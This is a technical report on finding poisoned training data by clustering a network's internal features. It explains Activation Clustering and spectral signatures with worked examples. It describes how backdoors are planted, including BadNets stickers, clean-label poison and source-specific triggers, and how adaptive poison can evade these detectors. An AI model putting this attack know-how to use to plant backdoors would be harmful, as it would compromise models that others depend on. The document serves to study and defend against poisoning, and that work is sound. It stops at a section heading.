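# Clustering and outlier detection in a network's features for finding poisoned training data

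## How training data is poisoned and why a network's features can reveal it

Data poisoning is an attack on a machine-learning model through its training data. The attacker adds examples to the training set or alters existing ones, and the victim then trains a model on the result. Attackers have many opportunities because the people who build large datasets take much of their material from strangers. *Dataset Security for Machine Learning* (Goldblum, Tsipras and colleagues, 2020) describes two routes. An outsider can put corrupted files on the web for a scraper to collect, or send them directly to a service that learns from its users, such as a chatbot or a spam filter. A model's size alone does not protect it. *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* (Davies and Gal, 2025) reports that 250 malicious documents were enough to compromise language models with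 600 million and 13 billion parameters, although the larger model trained on over 20 times more data. Anthropic, a partner in that work, adds that the planted behaviours were simple and low-stakes.

A few hundred poisoned examples among tens of thousands are hard to find by hand. Some defences train a neural network on the suspect data and then search for the poisoned examples in the network's features, the numbers it computes internally, because these examples often form a separate group there.

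### A sticker on a stop sign

The standard example is *BadNets* (2017), an early demonstration using road signs. The experimenters started from 8,612 images of US traffic scenes, added copies of stop signs bearing a small picture (a yellow square, a bomb or a flower, each about the size of a Post-it note), and labelled the copies as speed-limit signs. Models trained on this mixture classified between 90.3% and 94.2% of stickered stop signs as speed limits, depending on the sticker. On ordinary signs their average accuracy was 87.1% to 90.2%, against 90.0% for a model trained on clean data, so a developer testing on ordinary photographs would notice little wrong. The experimenters also stuck a real yellow Post-it on a stop sign near their office and photographed it. A poisoned model classified the sign as a speed limit with 95% confidence.

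In this example, the sticker is the trigger and the speed-limit class is the target class. The attack is called backdoor poisoning because the model predicts the target class when the trigger is present and behaves normally otherwise.

In *BadNets* the attacker also trained the model. The clustering and outlier-detection defences assume a weaker attacker. *Detecting Backdoor Attacks on Deep Neural Networks by Activation Clustering* (Chen, Carvalho and colleagues, 2018) rebuilt the stop-sign attack on another set of road signs. Its attacker can change some fraction of the training examples and their labels, but not the training process or the final model. *Spectral Signatures in Backdoor Attacks* (Tran, Li and Mądry, 2018) also assumes that the attacker knows the network's architecture and training algorithm, which is a sensible precaution because many people use the same few public designs.

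### Kinds of poisoning

In a backdoor attack, the attacker must plant poisoned examples and later show the trigger to the trained model. Targeted poisoning requires only the first step. The attacker picks one input in advance, such as a particular photograph of a stop sign, and shapes the training data so that the model misclassifies it. The photograph needs no trigger, such as a sticker, and other stop signs are unaffected. In *Poison Frogs! Targeted Clean-Label Poisoning Attacks on Neural Networks*, Shafahi, Huang and colleagues (2018) did this with training images that look ordinary to a person but have internal features close to those of the chosen input. One such image was enough when the victim retrained only the last layer of an existing network, while they used about 50 when every layer was retrained. A single poisoned image is hard to detect by looking for clusters because it does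 not form one.

The stickered stop signs are dirty-label poison, meaning that anyone who looks at the image can see that the label is wrong. In *Label-Consistent Backdoor Attacks*, Turner, Tsipras and Mądry (2019) tested how easily such poison can be found. They trained a classifier on 1,024 trusted images and used it to rank 50,000 other images, 100 of them poisoned, by how badly their labels fit. The 300 worst fits included about 20 of the poisoned images, whereas a random 300 would include fewer than one on average.

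Clean-label poisoning uses only examples whose labels look right, which makes it harder to carry out. When Turner and colleagues added the trigger only to correctly labelled images, the attack mostly failed. Even at 25% poisoning, it exceeded a 50% success rate for just one class. A network can learn to classify a correctly labelled image from its content, so it learns to rely little on the trigger. The attack became effective only after they made the images harder to classify, using changes small enough that the labels still looked correct.

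Backdoors also differ in which inputs the trigger works on. With an ordinary backdoor, the sticker makes the model classify any sign as a speed limit. With a source-specific backdoor, the sticker works only on certain classes, so it might change the model's answer for a stop sign but not for a yield sign. Gao, Doan and colleagues (2020), in *Backdoor Attacks and Countermeasures on Deep Learning*, note that most attacks and countermeasures concern the ordinary kind. But Tang, Wang and colleagues (2019), in *Demon in the Variant*, planted a source-specific backdoor by contaminating 2.1% of a traffic-sign training set. The model assigned 97% of triggered images from the source class to the target class, compared with 12.1% of triggered images from other classes.

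### What a network computes, and why poison stands apart

A neural network classifies an image by passing it through layers. Each layer computes a new list of numbers from the numbers it receives, and the last layer outputs one score per class. The list at a hidden layer is called the image's representation, features or activations. Detection methods commonly use the layer just before the output. In InceptionV3, a widely used image network, that layer produces 2,048 numbers per image.

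If R(x) is the representation of an image x, the score for "speed limit" is w·R(x) + b, where w and b are weights that training has fitted for that class. The network assigns the image to the class when this score is higher than the others, and many different combinations of the 2,048 numbers in R(x) can meet that condition. A genuine speed-limit sign can get a high score through features that respond to its digits and shape, while a stop sign with a sticker can get one through a feature that responds to yellow squares, so their representations may be far apart even though the images share a label.

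Several observations suggest that this is what happens. *BadNets* found three groups of neurons in the last convolutional layer that were active if and only if the sticker was present, while the sticker left the other neurons unaffected. Tang and colleagues pasted their trigger onto random images that belonged to no class. The network assigned at least 98.7% of these to the target class, even when every poisoned training example had come from a single source class, so the trigger was almost always enough by itself.

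*Revisiting the Assumption of Latent Separability for Backdoor Defenses* (Qi, Xie and colleagues, 2022) gives two explanations for why training separates poisoned examples from clean ones in the network's features. One is that the trigger's signal has to outweigh everything in the image that points to "stop sign", and a signal that strong pulls the poisoned examples away from the rest. The other is that the network fits the poisoned examples with a shortcut rule that ignores the image's content. It has in effect learned a second task, and nothing in ordinary training pushes two unrelated tasks towards a common representation. Chen and colleagues had earlier emphasized that poisoned images still resemble their source class, and that a network trained to distinguish stop signs from speed limits has to keep the features of those classes apart.

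These accounts predict slightly different clustering. If the trigger dominates, poisoned images from different source classes should cluster together, and Tang and colleagues saw roughly that with two classes of traffic sign. In Chen and colleagues' plot of handwritten digits, the poisoned images sit close to their source classes. Either way, the poisoned examples are separate from the genuine members of the target class, which is all the defences need. That separation is less certain with a source-specific backdoor, because the network must combine the trigger with the content of the image to assign the right label. Tang and colleagues found the resulting representations much harder to tell from clean ones.

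### Latent separability as an assumption

Defenders expect poisoned and clean examples in the target class to form distinct groups in representation space, and the examples in any other class to form a single group. Qi and colleagues named this expectation latent separability. The single-group condition matters because unpoisoned classes have subgroups too. The warning-sign class that Chen and colleagues used included signs for pedestrian crossings, merging lanes and traffic lights, and a natural split of that kind could be mistaken for poisoning.

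No theorem guarantees either part. Qi and colleagues confirmed the separation for a range of published attacks on CIFAR-10, a standard set of small photographs in ten classes. Then, without any control over training, they built poisoned data for which the separation failed but the backdoor still worked. In 2018 Chen and colleagues had seen no obvious way for an attacker without control over training to evade their defence. Many attacks happen to produce latent separability, but an attacker who knows about it can work to avoid it. *Backdoor Attacks and Defenses in Computer Vision Domain*, a 2025 survey by Abbasi, Zhang and colleagues, reports that filters based on activations or spectra are effective against many dirty-label poisons with a fixed patch as the trigger, but that many classical defences struggle once the trigger varies from image to image.

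### Why not cluster the images themselves?

Chen and colleagues found that clustering a trained network's features separated poisoned images from clean ones far better than clustering the raw pixels. They used MNIST, a set of handwritten digits, with 10% of each class poisoned and a trigger of inverted pixels in one corner. For each image, they compressed the output of the network's last hidden layer to ten numbers, then split each class into two clusters. The split matched the true division with 99.97% accuracy and an F1 score of 99.96%. (F1 is the harmonic mean of recall, the fraction of poisoned examples flagged, and precision, the fraction of flagged examples that are poisoned.) The same steps applied to the raw pixels gave 58.6% accuracy and an F1 score of 15.8%. Flagging nothing would have been 90% accurate, and flagging a random half of each class would give an F1 score of about 17%.

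Detection from raw pixels improved when more of the data was poisoned. At 33% of each class, accuracy rose to 90.8% and the F1 score to 86.38%, so the trigger can be detected in the raw data, at least on one of the easiest image datasets. On the photographs of CIFAR-10, Tran and colleagues could not detect it in the raw inputs, even after they turned off the random flips and shifts that move the trigger during training. Pictures of birds, for example, differ in so many ways that a small trigger is hard to pick out. Training amplifies the trigger's signal because the trigger predicts the label so well.

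Older outlier filters, which worked on raw inputs or on features fixed in advance, were also designed for a different kind of attack. Chen and colleagues describe methods from 2009 and 2017 that judge training examples by their effect on the model's accuracy. A backdoor barely changes accuracy on ordinary data, so these methods are likely to miss it. They also require repeated retraining, which is impractical for deep networks. Another 2017 defence, by Steinhardt and colleagues, removed outliers directly, but it was much less effective without a trusted dataset, and they evaluated it only against attacks meant to reduce overall accuracy.

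### The common procedure

The methods that work on learned features share a skeleton:

1. Train a network on the whole suspect dataset.
2. Run every training example through it and record the representation.
3. Group the representations by label.
4. Within each group, cluster the representations or give each one an outlier score.
5. Remove the examples in a suspicious cluster, or those with the highest scores.
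6. Train a new network on what remains.

The first step can deliberately produce a backdoored model, because the poison shows up only if the network has learned the trigger. Nobody deploys this first model. The methods differ mostly at the fourth step. Activation Clustering, from Chen and colleagues, splits each class into two clusters, while spectral signatures, from Tran and colleagues, scores examples along the direction in which their class varies most.

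Poisoned examples are also less rare within the class they are labelled as than in the whole dataset. *An Overview of Backdoor Attacks Against Deep Neural Networks and Possible Defences* (Guo, Tondi and Barni, 2021) distinguishes the poisoned fraction of the whole dataset from the poisoned fraction of one class, which this report calls the poison share. *Fusing Spectral Signatures and Activation Clustering for Backdoor Detection in Healthcare Imaging* (2026) gives the poison share as p/(q + p), where p is the poisoned fraction of the dataset and q is the fraction the target class originally made up. If 1% of the dataset is poisoned and the target class originally made up 9%, the poison share is 10%.

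The defender has the dataset, the labels and a network whose internals they can inspect. Someone who only downloads a finished model cannot cluster its training data; *A Novel Latent-Class Attack and its Detection by Class Subspace Orthogonalization* (2026) addresses this case by examining the model alone. The defender does not know the trigger, the target class or the amount of poison, which may be zero. They therefore have to search every class, and an algorithm set to find two clusters will return two even in a clean class. Some methods make extra assumptions. Tran and colleagues require an upper bound on the number of poisoned examples. Tang and colleagues assume a small clean dataset and tested sizes from 10% down to 1% of the training set. Activation Clustering needs no trusted data, although a clean set helps in choosing one of its thresholds.

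### Measuring success

Suppose 1,000 images in a dataset of 10,000 are labeled "speed limit", and 100 of them are stop signs with stickers on them. A detector flags 120 images in this class, 90 of them poisoned. Its recall is 90 out of 100, or 90%. Its false positive rate, the fraction of clean examples flagged, is 30 out of 900, or 3.3%. The defender does not know which class is poisoned, so they must also search the other 9,000 images, and at the same false positive rate they would discard 300 more clean images.

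Both figures depend on the detector's threshold, but AUROC does not. It is the probability that a randomly chosen poisoned example scores higher than a randomly chosen clean one, so 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect ranking. If three poisoned images score 9, 7 and 4 and four clean ones score 6, 3, 2 and 1, the poisoned image scores higher in 11 of the 12 possible pairs, and the AUROC is 0.92. A plain two-way split only labels each example yes or no, so there are no scores to rank. For that reason, *Fusing Spectral Signatures and Activation Clustering for Backdoor Detection in Healthcare Imaging* reports AUROC for its spectral scores and recall for its clustering, and the two numbers are not directly comparable.

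Attack success rate is a property of the trained model. If 200 test stop signs carry stickers and the model classifies 188 of them as speed limits, the rate is 94%. Turner and colleagues leave out test images that already belong to the target class, since those would count as successes even without a backdoor. After a clean-up, the defender retrains and measures the rate again, because recall alone does not show whether the backdoor is gone. In the example, ten poisoned images remain among the 880 left in the class. The number needed to sustain a backdoor varies a good deal. Chen and colleagues could not plant one in their road-sign network with 10% or less of the target class poisoned, whereas Tran and colleagues reached a success rate close to 90% on CIFAR-10 with 250 poisoned images, about 5% of one class.

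## Splitting each class into two clusters

Activation Clustering splits the training examples of each class into two groups. In a backdoor's target class, one group should contain the poisoned examples and the other the genuine ones. Chen and colleagues believed it was the first backdoor detector that did not require trusted data.

### From activations to two clusters

The defender runs each example through a network trained on the suspect data and records the last hidden layer's output as a list of numbers. On MNIST's handwritten digits, detection worked better with this layer alone than with earlier layers included. Chen and colleagues suggest that early layers only add noise because they respond to simple visual features that have little to do with poisoning.

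The defender then groups the lists by label. (The pseudocode in the 2018 paper groups them by the class that the network predicts. This makes little difference once the network has fitted its training data, poison included.)

Each list is still too long to cluster well. With thousands of dimensions, many small and irrelevant differences add up until a point's near neighbours are hardly closer to it than distant points are. Chen and colleagues therefore compressed each list to ten numbers with independent component analysis (ICA). Six or fourteen numbers worked about equally well.

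They found ICA more effective than principal component analysis (PCA), which finds the perpendicular directions along which the data vary most. The documentation for scikit-learn, a machine-learning library, describes ICA as whitening followed by a rotation. Whitening rescales the data to have equal variance in every direction, and the rotation finds the directions in which the data look least like a bell curve. A rotation leaves distances unchanged, so it cannot affect a clustering method that uses only distances. The advantage over PCA therefore probably came from the whitening. Vicente, Hoyer and Hyvärinen (2006), in *Equivalence of some common linear feature extraction techniques*, make a similar point about object recognition, where PCA with whitening may give the same results as ICA.

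The last step is k-means clustering with k = 2, which searches for two centres that minimise the sum of the squared distances from the points to their nearest centre. It starts with two guesses, assigns every point to the nearer centre, moves each centre to the average of its points, and repeats. For example, the points on a line might be 1, 2, 3, 10 and 11, with starting centres at 1 and 2. In the first round, only the point 1 belongs to the first centre, so the second centre moves to 6.5, the average of the other four. In the next round, 2 and 3 are closer to the first centre, so the centres move to 2 and 10.5 and then stop changing.

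Whitening can determine whether k-means separates the poisoned images from the clean ones. Suppose the images in a class vary mostly in brightness, with a variance of 10 along that direction, while the presence or absence of the trigger produces a variance of 3 along another. Splitting a normal distribution at its mean removes 2/π of its variance, or about 64%. A split by brightness therefore removes 6.4 units and a split by trigger at most 3, so k-means splits the class by brightness. After whitening, both variances are 1. The brightness split then removes 0.64, while the trigger split removes nearly 1 if the poisoned and clean groups are both compact. In that case k-means splits the class by trigger, provided that the trigger's direction is among the ten kept after compression.

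Chen and colleagues also tried three other clustering methods (DBSCAN, Gaussian mixture models and affinity propagation) and preferred k-means for both speed and accuracy.

### How well the clusters matched the poison

The experiments used two image datasets and one text dataset. In MNIST, Chen and colleagues attacked all ten classes at once by adding triggered copies of each digit labeled as the next digit up, with 9s labeled as 0. When 10% of the data was poisoned, clustering separated poisoned from clean examples almost perfectly in every class. The lowest accuracy was 99.89%, for the zeros. Results at 15% and 33% were almost the same.

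The second dataset, LISA, consists of video frames from a moving car. Chen and colleagues cut out the traffic signs, shrank them to 32 by 32 pixels and sorted them into five classes. They then added images of stop signs with an imitation Post-it note on them and labelled these images as speed limits. At poison shares of 15% and 33%, clustering separated the poisoned images from the clean ones without error.

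The text experiment used film reviews from Rotten Tomatoes. The poisoned examples were positive reviews with the signature "travelerthehorse" added at the end and the label changed to negative. With 10% of the negative class poisoned, the two clusters again matched the clean and poisoned reviews exactly.

A varied class is harder, because k-means might split it by its natural subgroups and leave poison in both clusters. Poison from several source classes might also split by source. To test both possibilities, Chen and colleagues merged the 7s, 8s and 9s of MNIST into one class and poisoned it with 4s, 5s and 6s. The clustering had an accuracy of 99.9% and an F1 score of 99.68%. They also poisoned LISA's mixed class of warning signs with stop signs and speed limits, and the clustering separated the poison perfectly.

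In Chen and colleagues' plot of the merged class, the 7s, 8s and 9s lie much closer to one another than to the poisoned examples. They suspect this is because the three digits shared a label, so the network never had to learn the differences between them. This explanation is plausible for digits, but it doesn't guarantee the same result for classes whose members look very different from each other, since a network may represent them differently even when training doesn't require it to.

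### Deciding whether a cluster is poison

k-means also returns two clusters for a clean class, so the defender needs a way to decide whether either of them is poison. Chen and colleagues proposed three tests and tried them on ten classes, each in a poisoned and a clean version.

The most reliable method was exclusionary reclassification. The defender removes a suspect cluster, trains a new network on everything else, and uses it to classify the removed examples. Let l be the number of removed examples that the new network assigns to the label they carried, and p the number it assigns to the most common other class. The defender treats the cluster as legitimate if l/p is above a threshold, normally 1, and as poison if it is below. In the second case, the poisoned examples probably came from the most common other class.

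Suppose a defender removes a cluster of 100 images labelled "speed limit". The new network classifies 4 of them as speed limits, 90 as stop signs and 6 as yield signs. The ratio is 4/90, or about 0.04, so the cluster is poison made from stop signs. The new network was not trained on stickered stop signs labelled as speed limits, so it has not learned to associate the sticker with that label. The defender also removes 400 images from the warning-sign class, and the new network classifies 340 as warning signs, 40 as speed limits and 20 as yield signs. The ratio is 340/40, or 8.5, so the defender returns the images to the dataset.

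In the experiments, the ratio was at most 0.13 for every poisoned class and at least 3.54 for every clean one. A few of these ratios do not match the percentages published beside them. For example, the percentages for the merged digit class are 5% and 90%, which would give a ratio of 0.06, but the published ratio is 0.01. None of these discrepancies is large enough to move a class across the threshold.

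Each round of the test requires training a new network. The test makes sense only for the smaller cluster. If a defender removed the genuine speed limit signs, the "speed limit" class would consist of stickered stop signs, and the new network would misclassify the genuine signs. The test also relies on the poison being mislabelled. A new network may well assign clean-label poison its given label, so the cluster would pass.

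Comparing the sizes of the clusters takes much less computation. K-means put over 99% of the poisoned examples in a different cluster from the genuine ones, so if 15% of a class is poisoned, one cluster will hold about 15% of its examples. Clean classes tend to split more evenly. A defender who is confident that no class is more than, say, 20% poison can flag any cluster that holds less than 20% of its class.

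The third test uses the silhouette score. For a single point, let a be the average distance to the other points in its cluster and b the average distance to the points in the other cluster. The point's silhouette is (b − a) divided by the larger of a and b, so a point with a = 4 and b = 5 scores 0.2. The score for the whole split is the average over all points. It is close to 1 for two tight, distant groups and close to 0 when the split divides one continuous cloud. Ideally the defender knows how a clean class scores. If not, Chen and colleagues suggest setting a threshold between 0.10 and 0.15 and treating the smaller cluster as poison when the score is above it.

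The table gives the size and silhouette results from Chen and colleagues for each class in its two versions.

| Class | Smaller cluster, poisoned | Smaller cluster, clean | Silhouette, poisoned | Silhouette, clean |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Digit 0 | 15% | 47% | 0.21 | 0.08 |
| Digit 1 | 15% | 42% | 0.33 | 0.11 |
| Digit 2 | 15% | 43% | 0.10 | 0.08 |
| Digit 3 | 15% | 44% | 0.21 | 0.08 |
| Digit 4 | 15% | 30% | 0.22 | 0.09 |
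| Digit 5 | 15% | 37% | 0.16 | 0.08 |
| Digits 7, 8 and 9 merged | 15% | 30% | 0.15 | 0.11 |
| Speed-limit signs | 15% | 37% | 0.13 | 0.11 |
| Warning signs | 29% | 45% | 0.09 | 0.09 |
| Negative reviews | 9% | 44% | 0.30 | 0.07 |

Cluster size works well when the poison share is 15% or less. But two clean classes split 70/30, almost exactly like the warning signs, where the poison share was 30%. Any size limit that catches the poisoned warning signs nearly flags the clean 4s too.

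Later results show the same difficulty. *Fusing Spectral Signatures and Activation Clustering for Backdoor Detection* (Tamang, 2026) flags the smaller cluster only if it holds at most 35% of its class. This rule never raised a false alarm on clean chest X-rays, but on clean CIFAR-10 photographs it did so in two of five training runs, flagging 1,731 and 1,499 of the 50,000 images. These counts would fit a single class of 5,000 splitting about 35/65 in one run and 30/70 in the other. A size limit also fails when the poison is no longer a minority, and Tamang's rule flagged nothing at a 50% poison share.

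The silhouette score is the weakest of the three tests. The poisoned 2s scored only 0.10 and the poisoned warning signs 0.09. A threshold of 0.15 misses both of these and the speed-limit signs, and the merged digits score exactly 0.15. A threshold of 0.10 flags three clean classes and still misses the warning signs. A threshold of about 0.12 would have caught eight of the ten with no false alarms, but a defender could not know that in advance.

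Clustering can succeed even when the score is low. k-means separated the poisoned warning signs perfectly, yet their score was no higher than that of the same class when clean. One likely reason is that the genuine warning signs vary so much that they lie far from one another, which raises a and lowers the silhouette even when the poison is in a cluster of its own. Chen and colleagues write that poisoned classes consistently scored higher than their clean versions, but the warning signs are the one exception in their results.

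*Quantization Blindspots* (2025), a study of how compressing a model affects backdoor defences, still uses this threshold. It flags a class if the smaller cluster is a clear minority and the silhouette is above 0.15. Of the ten poisoned classes above, the silhouette condition alone would miss four, including the merged digits.

### Inspecting a cluster and repairing the model

A person can check the result before deleting anything. For images, Chen and colleagues shrink the pictures in a cluster and tile them into a mosaic, or average them into one. In the poisoned zero class, one cluster's average image shows a 0 and the other's shows a 9. In the speed-limit class, the average of the smaller cluster shows a stop sign with a Post-it. Averaging works well here because the objects are centred and the trigger is always in about the same place. A mosaic is safer if the trigger's position varies,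 although neither method will reveal a trigger too faint to see.

For text, they removed common words, reduced the rest to their stems, and then used latent Dirichlet allocation, a method that finds groups of words that tend to occur together. In the larger cluster of negative reviews, with 4,798 examples, it found words such as "bad", "dull" and "never". In the smaller one, with 479, it found "travelerthehors", "good", "fun" and "funni". Praise in a cluster of supposedly negative reviews is suspicious even to someone who overlooks the odd signature. Reading a few of the reviews confirms the suspicion, since one calls its film the "best indie of the year, so far".

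A defender who has found the poisoned examples can delete them and retrain the network from scratch. Chen and colleagues offer a faster repair. They give the poisoned examples the label of their source class and continue training the existing network on those examples alone, so that it learns that a 4 with inverted pixels in the corner is still a 4. On MNIST this took 14 epochs (passes through the training examples), while retraining from scratch on the full dataset took 80. The 14 epochs were also shorter, because they covered only the relabelled images. If those made up a third of the data, the repair took about as much computation as five epochs on the full dataset.

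In a network trained with a 33% poison share, the repair reduced the error rate in every class from between 31% and 35% to between 0% and 1.6%. The test images included some with the trigger and some without.

Relabelling depends on knowing the right source class, and exclusionary reclassification does not always identify it clearly. When Chen and colleagues trained a new network without the poisoned cluster of speed-limit signs, it classified only 45% of the cluster as stop signs and none of it as speed limits. Poison can also come from several source classes. If a cluster contains 4s, 5s and 6s in equal numbers, a single new label is wrong for two thirds of it, so the defender would have to relabel the images one by one or delete them.

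### How far the original results carry

All these experiments used small images or short reviews, a conspicuous trigger that never changed, and visibly wrong labels. Chan and Ong (2019), in *Poison as a Cure*, repeated the method on CIFAR-10 with much worse results. They chose nine pairs of classes and, in each pair, gave 10% of the images in the first class the label of the second, so about 9% of the second class was poisoned. They tried two triggers on each pair, a picture laid over the whole image at 20% opacity and a single coloured pixel.

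Recall ranged from 6.4% to 96.2% with the faint picture and was below 50% for four of the nine pairs. It ranged from 25.4% to 97.4% with the single pixel. False positives were a more consistent problem. The method flagged between 14% and 50% of the clean images in the target class in 14 of the 18 experiments. In one case, it flagged 45% of the poisoned images and 50% of the clean ones, which is no better than flagging images at random.

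False positive rates this high suggest that k-means was mostly dividing the clean images by some natural difference among them. None of the three tests can correct such a split. In one single-pixel experiment, the flagged cluster would have contained about 2,330 clean images and 127 poisoned ones. Because the cluster is 95% clean, exclusionary reclassification would very probably classify it as legitimate, and the poisoned images would stay in the dataset.

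Chan and Ong suspect that the poor results on CIFAR-10 come from its classes. Cats and dogs look more alike than different digits or traffic signs do, so a poisoned cat may have features close to those of a real dog. The trigger must also matter, because one pair of classes gave a recall of 6.4% with the faint picture and 97.2% with the single pixel. Tamang reports a recall of 91.6% on CIFAR-10 at about the same poison share, with a solid white square as the trigger and poison drawn from all the other classes. Chan and Ong were also comparing Activation Clustering with a method of their own, and may have put less effort into tuning Activation Clustering. However, Guo and colleagues similarly write in their overview that k-means can separate the poison perfectly on both MNIST and CIFAR-10 when the trigger is easy to see, but often cannot when it is subtle.

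The poison shares in the original experiments, between about 10% and 33%, also made clustering easier. The earlier variance calculation shows roughly why. Let s be the poison share and d the distance between the averages of the poisoned and clean groups, measured in standard deviations within a group. Separating the two groups removes a fraction s(1 − s)d² / (1 + s(1 − s)d²) of the variance along the line between them. K-means will make this split, rather than cut through an ordinary bell-shaped spread, only if that fraction exceeds 2/π. At a 33% share, a distance of 2.8 standard deviations is enough. At 10% the groups must be 4.4 apart, and at 1% more than 13. Real features don't fit this model exactly, but the poison still has to be more distinct when its share is smaller.

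Chen and colleagues did not test poisoned shares below about 10%, but an attacker can use less, as Tran and colleagues did to plant a backdoor on CIFAR-10. Source-specific backdoors are another gap, because Tang and colleagues found that the poisoned examples in these attacks largely blend in with the clean ones.

The original results are good evidence that the method finds wrongly labelled examples carrying a fixed, visible trigger when they make up a tenth to a third of a class and the classes are easy to tell apart. But the evidence is weak for ordinary photographs, where the method's success varies widely with the trigger and the classes.

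### The version in IBM's toolbox

Activation Clustering is still available in the Adversarial Robustness Toolbox, a free Python library for testing and defending machine-learning models. In 2018, at the security conference Black Hat USA, IBM announced the release that added it. The announcement, IBM Research's *The Adversarial Robustness Toolbox v0.3.0*, acknowledges that attackers who know about a deployed defence can bypass it efficiently. IBM has since donated the library to the Linux Foundation's AI arm. Pepy.tech's *adversarial-robustness-toolbox*, a page that tracks downloads, lists 1.20.1, from July 2025, as the latest version and reports about 27,700 downloads by people and automated systems in one month of 2026. That figure covers the whole library, so it does not show how many people use this detector.

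The current documentation for the Adversarial Robustness Toolbox lists the method as ActivationDefence, under *art.defences.detector.poison*. This implementation offers only k-means for clustering, and ICA, PCA or t-SNE for reducing the dimensions. One of its rules for choosing the poisoned cluster picks the smaller of the two. If the classes of a clean dataset split as they did in the original experiments, that rule would discard between 30% and 50% of each class. Users therefore need the library's exclusionary reclassification as a second step. The library can also produce the mosaics and carry out the repair by relabelling. The entry for the method includes a warning about its limitations.

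Other implementations differ in ways that could affect results. BackdoorBench, a widely used set of tools for comparing backdoor attacks and defences, includes *defense.ac*, which reduces the dimensions with PCA and lets the user choose between four rules for picking the poisoned cluster. The Activation Clustering scores in two papers may therefore come from noticeably different procedures.

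## Scoring examples along the direction of greatest variance

Activation Clustering splits each class in two, and the defender must then decide whether either part is poison. Tran and colleagues' method, published the same year, instead scores every example, and the defender removes those with the highest scores. It relies on a pattern they call a spectral signature. When a class contains backdoor poison, its representations tend to vary unusually strongly in one direction, and the poisoned examples lie far out along that direction.

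### Computing the scores

As in Activation Clustering, the defender starts with the representations from a network trained on the suspect data. For each class, they then:

1. average the representations and subtract the average from each one, so that the class is centred on zero;
2. find the top singular vector v of the centred representations;
3. score each example by the square of its projection on v;
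4. remove the examples with the highest scores, 1.5 times as many as the assumed number of poisoned examples.

Finally, they retrain from scratch on what remains.

The centred representations form a cloud of points around zero. The top singular vector, v, is an arrow of length one pointing in the direction in which the cloud is most spread out, which is the first direction PCA finds. An example's projection on v is its position along that direction. The defender calculates it by multiplying the example's centred representation by v entry by entry and adding up the products. Squaring the projection removes its sign, which is arbitrary because an arrow pointing the opposite way would describe the same line.

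Suppose a class has five images and the network computes two features, one that responds to a sticker and one that responds to brightness. Two clean images have the representation (0, 1), two have (0, −1), and the poisoned image has (5, 0). The average is (1, 0), and subtracting it moves the clean images to (−1, 1) and (−1, −1) and the poisoned one to (4, 0). The variance is 4 along the sticker feature and 0.8 along brightness, so v points along the sticker feature. Each clean image scores 1 and the poisoned image scores 16.

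Simpler scores worked less well. Tran and colleagues also tried the length of each representation and its projection on a random direction, using a class with 5,000 clean and 500 poisoned images. The poisoned images' representations were slightly unusual in length, but many clean images had similar values. Projection on the top singular vector separated the two groups clearly.

### How poison changes the top direction

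Let e be the poison share and D the vector from the average of the clean examples to the average of the poisoned ones. The average of the whole class lies a fraction e of the way along D. The clean group's average is therefore eD away from it, and the poisoned group's average is (1 − e)D away. Weighting the squared distances by the size of each group gives the variance that the gap between them adds:

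(1 − e)·e²|D|² + e·(1 − e)²|D|² = e(1 − e)|D|²

The covariance matrix, which records how much the features vary and how they vary together, then has three parts:

(1 − e)Σ₁ + eΣ₂ + e(1 − e)DDᵀ

Here Σ₁ is the covariance within the clean group and Σ₂ is the covariance within the poisoned group. The last term adds variance only along D. If this term is large enough, the direction of greatest variance is close to D, and projecting the examples onto that direction separates the groups. In the five-image example, e is 0.2 and |D| is 5, so the term adds a variance of 0.2 × 0.8 × 25 = 4, which is all of the variance along the sticker feature.

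Tran and colleagues measured this effect in two attacks on CIFAR-10. In one, they added planes with a single grey pixel to the bird class. They report the spread along each leading direction as a singular value, whose square is the variance times the number of images. The top three singular values were 1,194, 1,116 and 968 for the birds alone, and 1,613, 1,207 and 1,130 with the planes included. The new second and third values are close to the old first and second, which suggests that the planes introduced a new top direction and moved the birds' original directions down one place. In the other attack, which added marked cars to the cat class, the top value rose from 1,017 to 1,884, and the new second value, 1,031, was again close to the old first.

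### A sufficient condition for separation

The 2018 paper also proves that the groups separate if they are far enough apart. Let σ² be an upper bound on the variance within either group in any direction. The condition is

|D|² ≥ 6σ²/e

If this condition holds, then for some threshold, less than a fraction e of the clean examples score above it and less than a fraction e of the poisoned examples score below it.

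The proof begins by showing that v points roughly along D. By definition, the variance along v is at least as large as the variance along D, which is at least e(1 − e)|D|². Variation within the groups can supply at most σ² of the variance along v, so the gap between the groups must supply the rest. That contribution is e(1 − e)(v·D)², and rearranging gives

(v·D)² ≥ |D|² − σ²/(e(1 − e))

When the condition holds and e is below one half, the subtracted term is at most a third of |D|². So (v·D)² is at least two thirds of |D|², which is at least 4σ²/e. The averages of the two groups are therefore at least 2σ/√e apart along v.

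The rest follows from Chebyshev's inequality, which holds for any distribution: at most a fraction σ²/t² of the examples lie further than t from their average. Setting t to σ/√e makes this fraction e. Nearly all of each group therefore lies within σ/√e of its own average, and the two ranges do not overlap. If the poison share is small, the average of the whole class is close to the clean group's, so clean examples get low scores and poisoned ones high scores. (At equal shares it lies midway between the groups, and their scores no longer differ.)

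The condition is more demanding when poison is rarer, because fewer examples contribute to the variance along D:

| Poison share | Distance that guarantees separation |
|---|---|
| 10% | 7.7σ |
| 5% | 11σ |
| 1% | 24.5σ |

Even when the condition holds, the clean-up may be imperfect. In a class with 5,000 clean and 500 poisoned images, e is 9.1%, so up to 454 clean images could score above the threshold and up to 45 poisoned ones below it. If those 454 clean images had the highest scores, removing the top 750 images would catch only 296 of the 500 poisoned ones.

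The condition also applies to distributions rather than finite samples. For real datasets, Tran and colleagues replace the 6 with 10 and require the number of images, n, to be at least proportional to d·log(n)/e, where d is the number of features. *SPECTRE* (Hayase, Kong and colleagues, 2021) used a similar network with 4,096 features per image. At a poison share e of 9.1%, d/e alone is about 45,000, while a poisoned CIFAR-10 class has 5,500 images. Unless the unspecified constant in the requirement is very small, the theorem does not cover the experiments.

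However, the condition is sufficient but not necessary, as the results for the bird and cat classes show. Adding 500 planes to the bird class moved its average by 6.19. Since this shift equals e|D|, the planes' average was about 68 from the birds'. The top singular value for the birds corresponds to a standard deviation of 16.9, so the distance was about 4.0σ. The same calculation gives 5.6σ for the cars in the cat class. Both distances are below the 8.1σ that the condition requires at this share of poisoned examples, yet the method missed only 7 of the 500 planes and none of the cars. Chebyshev's inequality covers even the worst-case distributions, and real features usually have fewer extreme values than those.

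### Results on CIFAR-10

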